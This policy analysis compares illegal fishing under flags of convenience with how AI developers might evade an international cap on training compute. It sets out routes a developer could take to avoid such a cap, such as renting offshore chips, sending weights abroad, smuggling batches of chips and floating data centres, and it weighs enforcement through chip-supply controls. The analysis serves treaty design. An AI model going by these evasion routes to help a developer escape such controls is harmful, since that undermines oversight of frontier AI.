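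Illegal fishing operators could often afford to lose a vessel. According to Le Billon, Ladefoged and Sumaila (2026), in *Casting light on the workings of illegal fishing markets*, toothfish operators in the late 1990s abandoned vessels when caught and bought others, because the fish usually earned more than a vessel cost. Fines were also too low to be a better deterrent. Le Billon and colleagues cite a 2006 calculation that fines for illegal fishing in general would have to rise 24-fold to make it unprofitable, even if the authorities detected one offence in five. At a detection rate of 5 to 10 per cent, which they consider more realistic, fines would have to be 74 to 173 times higher.

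Operators still had to get the fish to a buyer. In the first two periods, vessels landed an average of just over 200 tonnes at a time, mostly in Mauritius and southern Africa. After Mauritius and Walvis Bay closed to recorded illegal landings, operators turned to more distant ports, which took more time and fuel. They also appear to have transferred more fish at sea to cargo ships or licensed fishing vessels. Buyers have trouble telling illegal toothfish from the rest of the catch once it is in a licensed vessel's hold. According to Le Billon and colleagues, crews carrying illegal seafood of any kind usually mix it with legal fish, falsify catch reports and split a batch between several ports. In one toothfish case, a trial exposed bribes to port officials.

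CCAMLR and its members responded with patrols, port closures, catch certificates and diplomatic pressure, and the estimated illegal catch fell sharply. Agnew, Pearce and colleagues (2009), in *Estimating the Worldwide Extent of Illegal Fishing*, put it at 33,700 tonnes in the 1996/97 season and 3,600 tonnes in 2006/07, a drop of 89 per cent, which they credit to cooperation between governments. That may not explain the whole decline, because the depletion of stocks in South African waters also drove vessels away. Österblom and colleagues could not tell whether the vessels that disappeared had stopped fishing illegally or had moved to another ocean. Some of the remaining vessels had switched to gillnets, which made their catch hard to estimate.

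Even so, the toothfish case counts against the idea that vessels can escape catch limits just by changing flags. Operators could find a country willing to flag their vessels throughout the 15 years, but the illegal catch still fell because they also needed ports, supplies and buyers.

### Do vessels move to weaker flags?

Österblom and colleagues also tested whether vessels used the flags of worse-governed States as enforcement tightened. They scored each incident on the quality of the flag State's government, using the World Bank's indices of government effectiveness, regulatory quality, rule of law and control of corruption. Then they averaged the scores for each year and fitted a straight line to the 15 averages.

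The line falls by about 0.12 points a year, or about 1.7 points over the whole period, on a scale that runs from roughly –2.5 to 2.5. Time accounts for 75 per cent of the variation between years (R² = 0.75, p < 0.001). The share of incidents that involved CCAMLR members' flags also fell, though less regularly (R² = 0.32, p < 0.02). Political stability scores fell only about half as fast as the other indices. The operators seem to have preferred States too weak to police a fleet but calm enough to keep a register open. The paper calls this process "fishing down the governance index".

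The trend is clear, but its cause is uncertain. The study has no comparison group, such as a similar fishery without tougher enforcement. The group of vessels also changed between periods. Only three of the 30 vessels in the second period had appeared in the first, and 13 of the 26 in the third had appeared in the second. The average could have fallen partly because operators with respectable flags gave up, leaving those who had used weak flags all along. Recorded changes of flag rose from one in the first period to five in the second and nine in the third, which is not many for such a large shift.

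There is some direct evidence of moves, however. Two vessels recorded fishing under members' flags later appeared under the flags of Togo or Equatorial Guinea. Six more vessels on CCAMLR's blacklist had made the same change at some point. The count of flag changes is also too low, since the study counted a change only when it fell between two known incidents. A vessel seen under two names may appear in the data as two vessels, and skilled operators may not appear at all. Each flag State gained suspect vessels for a few years and then lost them, presumably because it struck them off, while another State's count rose. Deliberate reflagging is the most natural explanation, but the study does not establish how much of the trend is due to it.

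Jaeyoon Park and colleagues studied changes of flag on a far larger scale in *Tracking elusive and shifting identities of the global fishing fleet* (Science Advances, 2023). Park works for Global Fishing Watch, which tracks fishing vessels by satellite and explains the method in *New Fusion of Global Datasets Advances Understanding of Vessel Identity and Activity*. The team matched the identities of about 200,000 vessels, collected from more than 40 public registries, with over 100 billion positions from the automatic identification system (AIS), the radio transponders that ships carry to avoid collisions. Because sources often spell names and call signs differently, the team used a program to score how similar they were. This produced a history for each vessel that continued through changes of name and flag.

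Global Fishing Watch's *Scientific study fuses multiple data sources to advance global understanding* summarizes the main results of a study of 35,000 commercial fishing and support vessels over a decade. Reflagging involved 116 States, but about a fifth of them accounted for some 80 per cent of reflagging. Much of it took place in a few ports, especially Las Palmas, Busan, Zhoushan and Kaohsiung. Vessels there often switched between the flags of two other countries without ever entering a port in either. Fleets in which reflagging was common were more than five times as likely to consist of foreign-owned vessels.

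These numbers show that reflagging and foreign ownership are routine and that a limited number of States and ports handle most cases, which is useful to anyone who wants to put pressure on those States and ports. The numbers do not measure evasion, because both practices are lawful.

In the study's best-known finding, vessels that were "internationally unregulated or not publicly authorized" did close to 20 per cent of the fishing on the high seas. "Unregulated" means the vessel fished outside any RFMO's area, whatever its flag, which differs from FAO's main use of the word. "Not publicly authorized" means the vessel fished inside an RFMO's area without appearing on a public list, and Park warns that such lists may be incomplete or out of date. The data also miss vessels that switch off their AIS, and cover few that are shorter than 24 metres. The true share of unauthorised fishing could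 therefore be higher or lower than 20 per cent.

### How much fish is involved

The most widely quoted estimate of the world's illegal catch, 11 to 26 million tonnes a year, comes from Agnew and colleagues. They examined 292 fisheries in the waters of 54 countries and in 15 regions of the high seas. For each fishery, they set a lower and an upper bound using estimates from earlier studies based on surveillance, trade data, stock surveys or expert opinion. Where there was little evidence for a period, they adjusted the bounds according to known changes in how the fishery was managed.

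Averaged over 2000 to 2003, the lower bounds add up to 5.1 million tonnes and the upper bounds to 12.0 million. The fisheries in the sample made up 46 per cent of the reported world catch, so dividing both totals by 0.46 gives a worldwide estimate of about 11 million to 26 million tonnes. The estimated loss is worth $10 billion to $23.5 billion a year. The calculation assumes that illegal fishing is as common in the other 54 per cent as in the fisheries sampled.

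*Estimating illegal fishing from enforcement officers* (Donlan, Wilcox and colleagues, 2020) calls existing approaches to estimating illegal fishing "sometimes controversial", though it does not single out Agnew and colleagues, and proposes structured surveys of fisheries officers instead. Agnew and colleagues (2009) report less confidence in their figures for the Northwest Pacific than in the others, yet this region supplies more than a quarter of the total at either bound. They also could not get good estimates from the United States. Global Fishing Watch still quoted the $23.5 billion figure in 2023, two decades after the catches on which it is based.

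Le Billon and colleagues give a newer estimate of 8.4 to 15.4 million tonnes a year for 2015 to 2019, worth $6.2 billion to $12.2 billion, or 8 to 15 per cent of the marine wild catch. This is not directly comparable with the earlier figure of 26 million tonnes because the method is different. They started from a reconstruction of the catches missing from official statistics and assumed that a certain share of these entered illicit trade. The same method gives 7.7 to 14 million tonnes a year for 2005 to 2014, so by a consistent measure the tonnage has risen slightly.

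Neither global estimate measures how much fish is caught by vessels that use foreign flags to escape catch limits. Agnew and colleagues counted illegal catches in national waters, many of them by vessels licensed to fish there, together with unreported catches in RFMO areas. The Antarctic, where flag-hopping is best documented, accounts for 9,593 tonnes in their data, less than 0.2 per cent of even the lower total for the fisheries they studied. Many offenders don't use a foreign flag. The fisheries intelligence group TMT found 972 industrial and semi-industrial vessels on illegal-fishing lists between 2010 and 2022. A third of them flew the flag of China, which has by far the largest distant-water fleet.

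Other owners choose a flag to gain access to a fishery rather than to escape a treaty. Ghana reserves its trawling licences for domestic companies and forbids foreign ownership of trawlers under its flag. According to Le Billon and colleagues, Chinese companies control many of these trawlers through Ghanaian front companies, which costs Ghana $14.4 million to $23.7 million a year in lost licence fees and penalties. Ghana is therefore both the trawlers' flag State and the coastal State whose rules they evade.

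## Could frontier AI training move in the same way?

A developer that wants to escape a compute cap has to move its legal seat, its staff, its chips, a single training job or the finished weights, because a training run has no flag to change. Moving some of these is even easier than changing a ship's flag. But the largest training runs need a great many chips at the destination, and few States have enough.

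### What a developer can move

The table gives rough figures, with a change of flag for comparison.

| What moves | Cost | Time | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's flag | Fees and paperwork | About a day | Anyone who checks the register |
| Legal seat | Small for a new subsidiary, very large for an established company | Days for a subsidiary, many months for the parent | Investors, tax authorities and the press |
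| Staff | Salaries, visas and housing | Months | Few people if a handful leave, everyone if hundreds do |
| Chips | About $30,000 for each H100, plus a building and power | Weeks for a thousand, years for 100,000 if there is no site yet | Perhaps only customs for a thousand, many governments for 100,000 |
| A job sent to rented chips | Rent | Hours, once there is a contract | The cloud provider |
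| Finished weights | Almost nothing | Minutes or hours | Possibly nobody |

Moving a company's legal seat looks most like changing a ship's flag, but it does the least to escape regulation. The chips are still subject to the law of the State where they are located, wherever the company is incorporated, and the old home State keeps its power over any staff, money and equipment that stay behind.

MIRI worries more about researchers leaving. It argues that so few people can advance the frontier that even a handful moving to a country outside its proposed agreement would help that country disproportionately. The draft agreement would therefore forbid nationals of member countries from assisting banned research anywhere in the world, and those who did would risk arrest. But researchers who emigrated would still need chips.

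Chips are small and light for their value. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so the servers for a thousand chips weigh about 16 tonnes and would fit in one cargo aircraft. A developer that rents chips abroad doesn't have to ship anything. It signs a contract with a cloud provider, uploads its code and data, and starts the run from its own office.

In the fishing analogy, a model's weights correspond to the catch rather than the vessel. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter is a one-terabyte file, which takes less than 15 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. A developer can therefore train a model in one State and run it in another. The developer needs a foreign host for only a few weeks or months to escape a cap that covers just training.

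### How the size of the run changes the problem

The length of a training run is its size in FLOP divided by the useful speed of its chips combined. An H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its peak. A thousand of them perform 4 × 10^17 a second, so they reach 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft, in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly the scale of the largest runs of 2025, uses 500 times as much compute as a run of 10^24 FLOP. The power figures below assume 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the power used by the server, network and cooling.

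| | Run of 10^24 FLOP | Run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Duration | 29 days | 145 days |
| Power | 1.4 megawatts | 140 megawatts |
| Price of the chips | About $30 million | About $3 billion |

The smaller run needs as much power as about 1,200 American homes, which an ordinary commercial data centre can supply. The larger run needs the power of 120,000 homes at a single site for almost five months, and very few sites can supply that at short notice.

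How easily a developer could escape the treaty's cap by moving offshore depends on how high the cap is. A developer could exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP in dozens of countries. Even a run ten times over that limit would need only 10,000 chips and 14 megawatts for a month. With a cap of 5 × 10^26, a developer would have to find one of the world's biggest clusters in a State that had not joined the treaty.

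How much a developer gains by moving also depends on how far its run exceeds 10^24 FLOP. Anyone can already download OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took several times that much computation to train. A developer that moved abroad for a run just above 10^24 FLOP would probably get a worse model than one it could have downloaded for free. To profit from moving, it would need a much larger run or better training methods.

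### Which States have the chips

Premise 2 of the argument requires one willing State. A haven for shipowners needs little more than a register, but a haven for AI training also needs chips and electricity.

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, counted the locations where six large American and Chinese cloud companies rented out computing power in October 2023. Thirty countries had at least one location with AI chips, but only the United States and the Netherlands had any with H100s, then Nvidia's newest chip. The census left out private clusters and did not measure how many chips each location had.

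Advanced chips have spread since then, but the United States still has 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity, according to an estimate cited in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026). China is a distant second. Counting the chips they rent abroad, Chinese developers have access to about an eighth of a world total equivalent to 20 million H100s, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

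Malaysia has become the main centre in South-East Asia, and Singapore has about 1.6 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*. Developers are also building large sites in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Europe has less computing capacity than its wealth would suggest. In *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, the AI policy writer Leicht puts the European Union's entire network of public supercomputers at roughly 57,000 AI chips, spread over many sites, compared with the million or so that Amazon is providing for a single American developer, Anthropic.

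A data centre in one country can be controlled by a company from another. Richardson and colleagues examined 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, using information up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated only 18 per cent of the projects, but these accounted for 48 per cent of the total investment. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share of investment was 56 per cent. The real shares may be higher, because the researchers could not identify an operator for about half of the projects. If a developer moves a training job from Virginia to an American-run data centre in the Gulf, the host State changes, but the data centre's operator is still subject to American law.

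Potential hosts also depend on foreign suppliers. In 2024 the Emirati company G42 had to sell its stakes in Chinese firms to keep its access to Nvidia chips, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits to ship American AI chips onward. The Emirati and Malaysian governments both want data centres, and either might welcome a developer fleeing a treaty. But unlike the Cook Islands with its ship register, they would risk billions of dollars of investment and their supply of new chips. Premise 2 is therefore weaker for large training runs than for ships, though it remains plausible for small runs.

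### Whether a whole company could leave

In a February 2026 essay for the AI safety group Redwood Research, *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, Anders Woodruff argues that a leading American developer could not leave the country even if it badly wanted to. He imagines a company that wants to end the American government's power over it. The company would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property abroad, because the government would keep that power if the company relied on American cloud providers.

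The president could stop the chips from leaving under existing export regulations, because carrying a controlled chip out of the country counts as an export even if nobody sells it. He could also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to freeze assets and block transactions with foreigners. The act requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, but Woodruff notes that the government has read those words broadly. Neither measure needs a vote in Congress, and violations can lead to prison.

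Secrecy would not help the company, because it would have to move millions of chips and hundreds or thousands of employees, whereas smugglers usually move chips in batches of a few thousand. If it abandoned its American assets instead, it would lose most of its computing power and its access to American investors and banks. Foreign banks that do business in the United States would have to stop dealing with it too. It could not easily buy new chips either, because the US government can threaten to cut foreign chipmakers off from American equipment and software.

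The figure for smuggling supports Woodruff's conclusion about frontier companies, but it also suggests that a low cap on training compute would be hard to enforce. A batch of 3,000 H100s would be far too small for a company that needs millions of chips, but it could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about ten days.

Leicht reaches a similar conclusion about Anthropic, which some Europeans hoped to attract after its dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026. The planned European data centres were years behind the American ones already under construction. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, and a move would have forced it to start again with investors on a less favourable exchange.

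Critics of Woodruff's argument ask why a government that lets Nvidia sell chips to China and lets American companies build data centres in the Gulf would become strict about a developer that wants to leave. He replies that the profits from chip sales stay in the United States and that the sales make other countries dependent on American technology. A government can also stop the sales later, but it would struggle to bring back a company that had left.

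His reply is convincing about a sudden exit but less so about a slow one, because chips already in the Gulf don't need another export licence. Woodruff expects a backlash against gradual moves too, but Leicht thinks allied democracies could attract a sizeable minority of American developers' computing power if they presented it as ordinary investment. A developer that had expanded abroad in this way would find it easier to leave later.

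Other critics suggest that a company could move its headquarters to Europe and keep using American data centres. This would leave the company exposed to the government it was trying to escape, and Leicht expects that Washington would cut off its remote access. Others doubt that American export rules cover model weights at all, which is a more serious objection. If a company could legally send its weights abroad, it would keep its most valuable asset, though it would still need chips to run and improve the model.

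Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold see more to gain from evasion. In the game from *AI regulation*, a company weighs the cost of complying against the cost of evading, and the government may lack the technical capacity or political will to respond. Other governments compete to attract AI companies and investment, and companies play them off against one another. *AI regulation* argues that technology companies have already captured Ireland's privacy regulator and so prevented enforcement of the EU's data protection law.

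Their example of a permissive destination is the United States. They think President Trump's January 2025 executive order, which withdrew several safety measures, may encourage companies to shift operations there. That is a plausible case of regulatory arbitrage, but the United States already has the most chips and the deepest capital markets. A company moving there gives up very little, whereas Woodruff's company would leave those chips and capital markets behind.

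A compute cap depends more on whether the United States joins than on whether any small State does. If the United States stayed outside, its developers would have no reason to move, and foreign developers would have an obvious place to go. If it joined, Woodruff's argument would be even stronger, because the government would want both to keep the companies in the country and to protect the treaty.

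### Chinese developers on rented chips

Chinese companies have already moved frontier training to other countries while remaining based in China. American export rules bar the sale of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China, but for years they did not stop a data centre in a third country from buying the chips and renting them to a Chinese customer. In *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, Jacobs relays a Financial Times report that the two companies were training their latest language models in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. The shift sped up after April 2025, when Washington restricted a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

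The Carnegie Endowment (2026) likewise concludes that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented chips in South-East Asia. They could have rented chips in the United States, but Carnegie's researchers think they preferred third countries because the US government can gather intelligence more easily at home.

One AI computing arrangement resembles those that shipowners use. ByteDance, the Chinese parent company of TikTok, planned to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia, with hardware worth more than $2.5 billion, according to The Decoder. The provider was Aolani Cloud, which investors had set up in late 2023 with a holding company in the Cayman Islands. Aolani said it complied with all export rules and its customers had no claim to the chips. Nvidia said the rules allowed such clouds "by design".

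A B200 does a little more than twice the work of an H100, so the planned cluster would equal roughly 80,000 H100s. It could complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about six months, and it would pass 10^24 FLOP in nine hours.

iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026) reports an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that data centres abroad would supply about 24 per cent of China's computing power by the end of 2026. Three quarters of that would come from South-East Asia. Combined with ChinaTalk's total, this implies the equivalent of some 450,000 H100s in the region, enough for four of the larger runs at once. The institute warns that such use is hard to measure because cloud providers rarely disclose their customers or how much each one uses.

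Malaysia's government had ordinary economic reasons to welcome the business. It hoped for many new jobs, up to 90 per cent of them for local workers, and it could offer cheap electricity and good submarine cable links. Much of the demand came from American companies, so the government did not have to think of Malaysia as a haven.

Using American chips abroad suddenly became harder for Chinese AI companies in November 2026. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that on 16 November the United States issued a rule against remote access to advanced American chips through third countries. Overseas data centres now need an American licence to rent significant computing power to Chinese companies. Those with existing Chinese customers have until February 2027 to get a licence or drop the customers, according to Mint's *A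 game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*.

Reuters' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* reports that some Chinese companies, expecting the change, contacted foreign data centres to reserve chips before the government acted. After the rule appeared, Tencent's president said it "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule for his company's next models, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. Bankers began to reconsider their plans to finance Aolani's chips for ByteDance.

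According to Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, Chinese developers were soon looking at data centres in the United States and Europe, which they might use through local companies with no obvious link to China. Industry insiders told the paper that this would be risky and that clusters big enough to train new models would be hard to find. DeepSeek, meanwhile, was training its next flagship model on Chinese-made Huawei chips. Under the rule, Chinese companies can still lease data centres in the United States itself, according to The Straits Times. The rule is an interim measure, but according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), a bill in Congress would permanently ban remote access to the most advanced chips.

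These companies were getting around a foreign government's export controls, with no apparent objection from their own. Their experience confirms that a developer can find a willing host and train a frontier model there while its staff and headquarters stay at home. It is not evidence of how easily a developer could defy a home State that had joined a cap and was trying to enforce it. A willing host may also not be enough, since the United States put the arrangement in doubt within days, without Malaysia's consent.

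### A lawsuit that turned on the place of training

The location of training has already helped a developer in an English court. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI, a London company, for copying its pictures to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial in June 2025, Getty dropped that claim because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. Stability had used Amazon's servers in the United States.

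Getty still argued that the finished model was an "infringing copy" of the photographs and that Stability had brought it into the country. The High Court rejected this in November 2025. It accepted that something intangible, such as a model, can be an "article" under British copyright law, but held that the model's weights are not a copy of the photographs because they neither store nor reproduce them. Getty won only on limited points about its trade marks, which had appeared as watermarks on some generated images. In December 2025, Getty got permission to appeal the ruling on the infringing copy.

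Stability's home State was the United Kingdom, but it trained its model in the United States, its host State, so English law did not apply to the training. Nobody had to show that Stability chose the location to avoid English law. Getty could still sue in the United States, and it did.

Copyright is unusually territorial, however, and governments could write a compute cap to apply abroad, since a State can forbid its own companies to do something in another country. The words "any entity within its jurisdiction" in MIRI's draft could cover a British company's training run on American chips, but a domestic law would have to cover such runs explicitly. If it covered only training on British soil, a developer could avoid it by renting cloud computing abroad.

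### Ships and satellites

A data centre on a ship would be under a literal flag State, whose law would govern training on the high seas. So far, companies have built floating and underwater data centres only on a small scale and close to land. Nautilus Data Technologies opened one of about 7 megawatts on a barge in the port of Stockton, California, in 2021, where American law applies. Microsoft tested a sealed data centre on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and a Chinese company has put commercial ones in coastal waters off Hainan.

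Seven megawatts would power about 5,000 H100s, which could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in six days. A converted cargo ship might therefore be large enough to evade a low cap. Its owner would still have to obtain and cool the chips, keep the ship fuelled, and find a flag State willing to ignore what was on board. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would need 140 megawatts and therefore a floating power station, which is hard to hide from satellites.

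Orbital data centres are much further from being useful. In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with a single H100 and used it to train a tiny language model. That chip would take 79 years to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP. A Chinese group launched 12 computing satellites in May 2025, but together they were only about as fast as a few H100s. Companies have announced constellations thousands of times larger, but these are still only plans.

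AI training on a satellite would still be subject to national law. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the State that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, and States are responsible for what their private companies do in space. A developer could try to register its satellite in a State with lax rules, as a shipowner does, but it would also have to launch the satellite, and most commercial launches take place under the law of a major power.

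### How much evasion a cap can tolerate

Fisheries can survive some cheating, but many supporters of a compute cap think they can't accept any. MIRI fears that "one uncautious non-party AI project" could make every member's restraint useless, because it believes a superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone, wherever its developer was based.

On that view, even good enforcement may fail. Suppose ten developers try to escape, and the treaty's members have a 90 per cent chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. The chance that they stop all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, so the chance that at least one escapes is about 65 per cent.

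Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject this fear. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that a capable model does not automatically gain power over the world. Its effects depend on how people deploy it, which takes time, and on defences that can improve in the meantime. They also think that keeping AI in a few hands makes society more fragile, because the policy fails as soon as one model leaks. If they are right, governments can manage an escaped training run, and the standard from fisheries is about right for AI. MIRI replies that nobody would get a second chance to improve the defences after the first superhuman system. The two sides disagree about whether a model could become capable enough to defeat every attempt to contain it, and the record of illegal fishing provides no evidence on that question.

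Even if MIRI is right about superhuman AI, not every developer that escaped the rules would cause human extinction. The 30 or so models that developers had trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025 did not do so, and a developer that fled with a thousand chips would, with today's methods, produce a weaker model. The draft's low cap therefore leaves a margin of safety, which partly makes up for how easy the cap is to exceed.

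That margin would shrink as training methods improved. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP will match a present run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in less than six years. MIRI expects much slower progress in a country outside the treaty that has few chips, since researchers need computing power to test new methods. If so, the members could tolerate a few small training operations escaping the treaty for some years, provided they kept large clusters out of reach of anyone outside it.

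## Port-state measures and their equivalents for AI

A vessel that escapes a catch limit by changing flag still has to land its fish and buy fuel somewhere. Governments therefore use access to ports to regulate vessels that they cannot control at sea. AI developers similarly depend on chips, and some writers propose using control over the chip supply in the same way.

### Why a port State may act

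The ten members of the tuna treaty have almost no power over a vessel from the eleventh State on the high seas, but a member gains power over the vessel when it enters that member's port. A port lies within a State's territory, and customary international law gives foreign ships no general right to enter it, except in distress. Because the vessel has come by choice, the port State can set conditions for the visit, and Article 25 of UNCLOS allows the port State to take the steps needed to prevent breaches of them.

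This is compatible with the rule that a treaty cannot bind an outsider. The eleventh State still has no obligations to the members, and its vessel may go on fishing, but the members refuse to service it in their ports. Refusing service is also legally safer than prosecuting the crew for what they did on the high seas, where the flag State has jurisdiction.

Trade law can still restrict port-state measures. In the 1990s Chile stopped Spanish vessels from landing swordfish caught on the high seas next to Chilean waters. The European Community complained to the World Trade Organization in 2000 that Chile was obstructing the transit of goods, while Chile took the conservation dispute to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The two sides suspended the cases in 2001 and later settled, so neither body decided which obligation took priority.

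### A port call under the FAO agreement

Port measures became an important fisheries tool in the early 1990s, according to Doulman and Swan (2012), in *A guide to the background and implementation of the 2009 FAO Agreement*. The main treaty is FAO's *Agreement on Port State Measures*, which opened for signature in November 2009. It covers foreign fishing vessels and the ships that supply them or carry their catch. If the tuna vessel from the eleventh State wants to use a port in a country that has joined, the procedure is as follows:

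1. The vessel must choose one of the ports that the country has designated for foreign fishing vessels.
2. Before arrival, it sends a request that gives its identity, flag, owner, fishing authorisations and catch on board. It must also list any fish that it took from other vessels at sea.
3. Officials check the request. If they have sufficient proof of IUU fishing, such as the vessel's presence on an RFMO's list of offenders, they must refuse entry. They may instead admit the vessel solely to inspect it and take action at least as effective as a refusal.
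4. If the vessel is already in port, they must deny it landing, processing, fuel, supplies and repairs when it lacks a valid authorisation. They must do the same if the flag State does not confirm within a reasonable time that the catch complied with the RFMO's rules.
5. Inspectors examine the documents, fishing gear, holds and fish. If they find clear grounds to believe that the vessel has engaged in IUU fishing, the port State must deny it the same services.
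6. The port State sends the results to the flag State and, where appropriate, to other States, RFMOs and FAO. It also notifies the flag State when it refuses entry or services.

A port state needs less proof to deny a vessel services than to refuse it entry. Reasonable grounds for suspicion are enough, unless the vessel can show that it followed the rules. Services essential to the safety of the crew or the ship remain available.

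The penalty is commercial, and the agreement does not require port States to fine the vessel or confiscate its catch, though they may go further under their own laws. A vessel turned away from one port keeps its fish and can try another, so the notices to other States matter a great deal.

Taiwan has a large fishing fleet but cannot join most treaties, so the agreement also lets entities that cannot become parties declare that they will act consistently with its terms. Taiwan is even more important to the supply of AI chips than to fishing, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar declaration for it in their draft treaty.

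### How much governments use it

The agreement entered into force on 5 June 2016, according to FAO's *10th Anniversary of the PSMA* (2026). By September 2026 it had 86 parties, representing 110 FAO members because the European Union counts as one party. According to an FAO statement reproduced in Maritimafrica's *FAO Members celebrate 10th anniversary of landmark fisheries treaty*, the agreement binds almost three quarters of coastal States, and the parties have designated almost 700 ports. The parties include China, which has a large distant-water fleet, and Liberia and Panama, which have big open registries.

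Inspectors can share their reports through FAO's Global Information Exchange System. At their April 2025 meeting, the parties called information exchange the "backbone" of the agreement, according to FAO's *Report of the Fifth Meeting of the Parties* (2026).

The most complete figures on use come from FAO's *Results of the 2024 questionnaire for the review and assessment* (2025), in which 61 parties, or 77 per cent of those at the time, described their own practice. They reported 13,867 requests to enter port, 12,617 entries and 22,198 inspections a year. Inspections exceed entries mainly because some parties gave a figure for inspections but not for entries. FAO's anniversary statement also gives more than 22,000 inspections a year, probably based on the same answers.

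Few parties have ever refused entry to a vessel. In the survey, 83 per cent had measures for doing so when they had sufficient proof of IUU fishing, but only 24 per cent of those, or about a dozen countries, had ever used them. Eighteen per cent of parties had denied a vessel the use of a port after an inspection. Only 61 per cent said they sent inspection results to the flag State, although the agreement obliges all of them to.

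Regional figures are similar. The Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC), an RFMO for tuna, received 816 port inspection reports between April 2024 and August 2026. Yet investigations that began with such reports led to only five cases of port denial between 2012 and 2025, according to WCPFC's *Annual Report on Port Inspections and Implementation Standards for Port State Measures* (2026). These low numbers could mean that offenders avoid well-run ports or that inspectors fail to catch them, and the counts alone don't show which.

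### Merchant ships and the rule for outsiders

Port inspection has a longer record in merchant shipping. After the Liberian-flagged tanker *Amoco Cadiz* spilled its cargo off Brittany in 1978, European governments wanted stricter control of foreign ships. In 1982 the maritime authorities of 14 countries signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, which now covers most of Europe's coast and Canada. The Tokyo Memorandum followed for the Asia-Pacific region in 1993. Both are agreements between maritime authorities, not treaties, on how to inspect foreign ships under the safety, pollution and labour conventions that their States have already joined.

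Port authorities in each regional system share a database and choose which ships to inspect by risk, based on a ship's age, type and inspection history and the records of its flag and operator. Under the Paris system, a high-risk ship is due for inspection five to six months after its last one, and a low-risk ship after two to three years. The inspector starts with the certificates and a walk around the ship, and looks more closely if something seems wrong. A dangerous ship stays in port until the owner has repaired it, and repeated detentions can lead to a ban from the whole region. In a typical recent year, authorities in the Paris system carried out about 17,000 inspections and those in the Tokyo system about 30,000. Roughly 3 or 4 per cent ended in detention.

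The conventions cover ships from non-parties through a rule of "no more favourable treatment". MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, requires its parties to apply its standards to visiting ships from non-parties as far as necessary to deny those ships an advantage. The conventions on safety, crew training and seafarers' working conditions have similar rules, and both memoranda follow them.

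Dutch inspectors can hold a tanker calling at Rotterdam to MARPOL's standards even if its flag State has never joined the treaty, so the flag gives the owner no advantage there. An owner who wants to trade with MARPOL's members therefore has to build and run the ship much as if the flag State had joined.

This is more effective than fishing port measures at stopping vessels from avoiding the rules by registering in non-party states, for two reasons. Merchant ships have to call at ports to do business, often in rich countries, whereas fishing vessels can work for months at sea and send their catch ashore on other ships. Merchant inspectors can also find defects such as a cracked hull by examining the ship itself, but fisheries inspectors have to work out where and how the crew caught the fish weeks earlier.

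### Do port measures reduce illegal fishing?

Some of the most encouraging evidence for port-state measures comes from the Barents Sea cod fishery. In the early 2000s, Russian trawlers were catching far more cod than their quotas allowed and transferring it at sea to refrigerated cargo ships, which landed it in other European countries. Norway's fisheries directorate compared vessel movements and landings with the quotas and estimated the excess at more than 100,000 tonnes in 2005.

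From May 2007 the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission, the RFMO for the neighbouring high seas, barred foreign vessels from landing frozen fish in its members' ports until the flag State confirmed that the vessel had enough quota and had reported the catch. Norway's estimate of the excess fell to about 40,000 tonnes in 2007 and 15,000 in 2008, and Norway found none for 2009.

This is a before-and-after comparison without a control group. The decline had begun before the new rule, Norway and Russia were tightening their own controls at the time, and Russia disputed the Norwegian estimates. Even so, the rule probably helped, because it blocked the route by which the excess fish had reached the market.

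However, the cod case is less relevant to flags of convenience. Russia belonged to the commission and had agreed to the quotas, so there was some reason to trust its confirmation. A State that sells its flag to vessels escaping a treaty might confirm whatever the owner asked.

The toothfish fishery is a closer match because many of its vessels flew the flags of countries outside the treaty that governed it. Port closures in Mauritius and Namibia raised operators' costs, but governments took several other measures in the same years, so nobody can say how much of the fall in illegal fishing each one caused.

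A better test would track individual vessels before and after a port State joined the FAO agreement, including those that moved to other ports. Otherwise, a drop in suspicious landings in one country might only reflect a shift to a neighboring one. The parties to the agreement are still working out how to measure its success. FAO reports that at the 2025 meeting they supported developing simple indicators of effectiveness.

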